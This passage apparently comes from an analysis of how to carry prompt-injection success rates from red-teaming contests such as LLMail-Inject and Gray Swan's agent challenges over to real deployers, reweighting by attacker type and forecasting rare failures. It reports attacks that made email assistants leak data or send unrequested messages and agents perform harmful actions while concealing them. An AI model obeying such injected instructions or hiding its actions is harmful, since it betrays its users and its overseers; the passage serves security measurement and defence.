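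| Gray Swan and UK AI Security Institute agent challenge, 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About 900 | $171,800 | More than 62,000 of 1.8 million (3.4%) |
| Gray Swan indirect prompt injection contest, results published 2026 | 464 | 585 | $40,000 | 8,648 of 271,588 (3.2%) |

The success rates aren't directly comparable, because the contests used different models and defences and defined success differently.

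Entrants in Microsoft's LLMail-Inject challenge attacked a simulated email assistant. They wrote emails that had to reach the assistant, get past its defences and make it send a message its user had not asked for. They knew which defence they faced and learned how far each attempt got, but they couldn't see the model's answers.

MSRC's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* describes the four best teams. A solo entrant won. A five-person team from the security company Trend Micro came second and said its experience of building prompt injection detectors had helped early on. Tran Huu Bach, who came third, had approached the contest "like solving a puzzle". Another Trend Micro employee came fourth. The top four therefore included both professionals and people who may simply have enjoyed the contest.

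The success rate depends heavily on whether one counts attempts or teams. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 1% of attempts in the first phase succeeded. But in one scenario, where attackers had to steal a profit forecast from another email, 60% of the teams that tried eventually beat a text classifier protecting OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. When the organisers combined all the defences, 17% still got through. The number of teams is also uncertain, because MSRC counted 224 and Abdelnabi and colleagues counted 292.

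Teams that eventually beat the text classifier failed 89 times on average before their first success, and teams that beat a language model screening the emails failed 506 times. Irarrázaval's attackers sent an average of three emails each, so we can't infer much from his result about what someone would achieve with several hundred. According to hackmyclaw (2026), he also threatened to limit or ban anyone who automated mass-sending, which ruled out the kind of program that Nasr and colleagues used.

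The number of failures varied widely around the averages. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the standard deviation would be about equal to the average. For the text classifier, the reported standard deviation was 426, nearly five times the average. Some of this variation comes from combining easy and hard tasks, but some teams were probably also much better than others.

Participants in Gray Swan's contests had varying experience of red-teaming. In the 2025 challenge, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), they attacked 22 models and could win money for the number of successes, for speed and for being first. All 22 models eventually failed on every type of behaviour tested. The success rate averaged 12.7% per user session, almost four times the rate per attempt.

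*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the later contest, in which the 50 most active of 464 entrants accounted for about 88% of the activity. The contest's success rates therefore mainly describe those 50 people. A deployer who expects hundreds of casual attackers and few determined ones would need a separate rate for the other 414.

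Both Gray Swan contests hid the models' names. In the later one, each entrant saw the models under different random names, and most models attracted between 130 and 160 attackers. Hiding the names makes the comparison between models fairer but also removes the effect of the deployer's fame. A contest like this can help estimate how often attacks succeed, but not how many attackers a famous deployer should expect or who they will be.

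The prizes in the three larger contests came to between 3 and 15 cents per attempt, so many entrants probably took part for fun, practice or reputation, as volunteer jailbreakers do. A thief who could empty a company's bank account would have a stronger reason to keep trying than these entrants had.

### Reweighting by attacker type

*Gandalf the Red* (2025) describes an online game in which players try to make a model reveal a password, and treats each player's session on a level as a random draw from the population of attackers facing that level's defence. Players need the password to move on, so those on later levels have already beaten the earlier ones. Comparing the raw success rates of two levels would therefore compare different groups of players.

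To carry a result to another deployer, one first divides the tested attackers into types and finds the success rate for each. The second deployer then estimates what share of its own attempts each type will make. Its expected success rate per attempt is

p = Σ sₜ × pₜ

where sₜ is the share of attempts from type t, pₜ is that type's success rate, and Σ means adding up over all the types. Finally, the deployer puts this p and its own expected number of attempts into 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

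The figures in this example are invented. "Specialists" are people who can spend months on one target, such as a well-funded competitor's staff.

| Invented figures | Success rate | Share in contest | Share at hobbyist's bot | Share at laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual attackers | 0 | 90% | 99.5% | 98% |
| Skilled attackers | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Specialists | 1 in 20 | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
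| **Overall success rate** | | 0.01% | 0.0005% | 0.0265% |
| **Attempts** | | 6,000 | 40 a year | 1 million a year |
| **Expected successes** | | 0.6 | 0.0002 a year | 265 a year |

The contest has a 55% chance of ending with no successes. Even if its organisers learned the exact overall rate of 0.01%, neither of the other deployers could safely use it. The hobbyist would overestimate his risk twentyfold, because the contest attracted many more skilled people than his bot will. The laboratory would expect 100 successes a year instead of 265, because 250 of the 265 come from specialists, who never entered the contest. Those 250 would probably also do the most harm.

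These estimates depend on each group's share of attempts, which nobody knows. If specialists made 0.05% of the attempts against the laboratory's AI instead of 0.5%, with casual attackers making up the difference, the laboratory should expect only 40 successes a year, and the contest would overstate the laboratory's risk too. A tenfold error in such a small share is easy to make, because a specialist's failed attempt can look like a casual attacker's.

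A deployer that can't estimate the shares can still use the most skilled type's success rate as a ceiling, since an average can't be higher than its largest component. In the example, that means assuming 1 attempt in 20 succeeds. A laboratory might reasonably plan for that rate when protecting its most valuable secrets, but it would be far too pessimistic for the birdwatching club.

Organisers could make reweighting easier by publishing success rates broken down by entrants' experience and persistence. The LLMail-Inject data include an anonymous team number and a time for each attempt, so other researchers can at least separate persistent teams from those that soon gave up. But even the most persistent teams may not resemble a foreign intelligence service.

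### When the product also changes

Reweighting assumes that each type of attacker would succeed equally often at both deployers, but success rates can differ greatly between two products that run on the same model. VentureBeat reports results from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind Irarrázaval's assistant. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A club whose assistant clicks through websites therefore can't rely on the email result, even if it uses the same model and attracts the same attackers.

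Abdelnabi and colleagues tested more directly whether attacks on one product work on another by replaying attacks from their contest on GPT-4o. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time in the original email assistant and 37% in a simulated coding assistant. Nobody had tailored them to the coding assistant, so an attacker who did might have succeeded more often.

Whether a red-team result carries over also depends on which models the two deployers use. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in their contest, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others, but none of the attacks they replayed from Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A hobbyist with a cheaper model should therefore worry about attacks that beat a strong one, but can't assume that his model will resist everything the strong one resists.

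Contest conditions can also make attacks easier or harder than they are in real life. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, attackers saw the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, and the organisers asked companies to switch off any separate filters. The researchers therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But in most scenarios an attack counted only if the model also hid what it had done. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, while the official success rate against it was 8.5%, so an attacker who didn't mind being noticed could have succeeded nearly twice as often.

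Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times in 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer three-week bug bounty that targets production agents, including the software that connects the model to its tools. The bounty's results should be closer to those for real products, although the prizes will still influence who takes part.

### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

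A famous deployer also has to worry about failures too rare to appear in testing. If each request has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, a test of 1,000 requests has only a 1% chance of producing one. Over 100,000 requests, the chance is 63%.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict such failures from between 100 and 1,000 test requests. A model's answers vary, so a request that it usually refuses may occasionally get a harmful answer. If it does so 3 times in 500, the request has a probability of 0.6%. The test therefore yields a probability for each request, not just a pass or a fail. The chance of at least one failure across n different requests is

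1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

which is the same as the earlier formula if all the probabilities are equal.

Most of the danger often comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and a larger deployment will include worse ones than the test did. To estimate how much worse, the researchers convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

They plot each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. The points lie roughly on a straight line. Extending the line shows what score to expect from the worst request in 10,000 or 100,000.

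The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is imprecise, but a developer who has seen no failures would otherwise have little basis for a forecast. In tests of the single worst request, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

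The forecasting method used by Jones and colleagues accounts for a change in the number of requests but not in who sends them. They assume that the test requests and the later ones come from the same source, and they say that real adversaries may adapt. In their misuse tests, a language model wrote all the requests. A forecast based on requests from curious users could therefore be accurate for a million more curious users but badly wrong once specialists arrive. A developer could try making a separate forecast for each type of attacker and weighting it by that type's share, but the shares would still be unknown.

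Irarrázaval's emails all failed, but the method could still get more information from them. He would have to send each one repeatedly to fresh copies of the assistant and count how often the secret leaked. At the five cents an email he paid in the first three days, testing 500 emails 100 times each would cost $2,500, which is a lot for a weekend project, though a laboratory could easily afford it.
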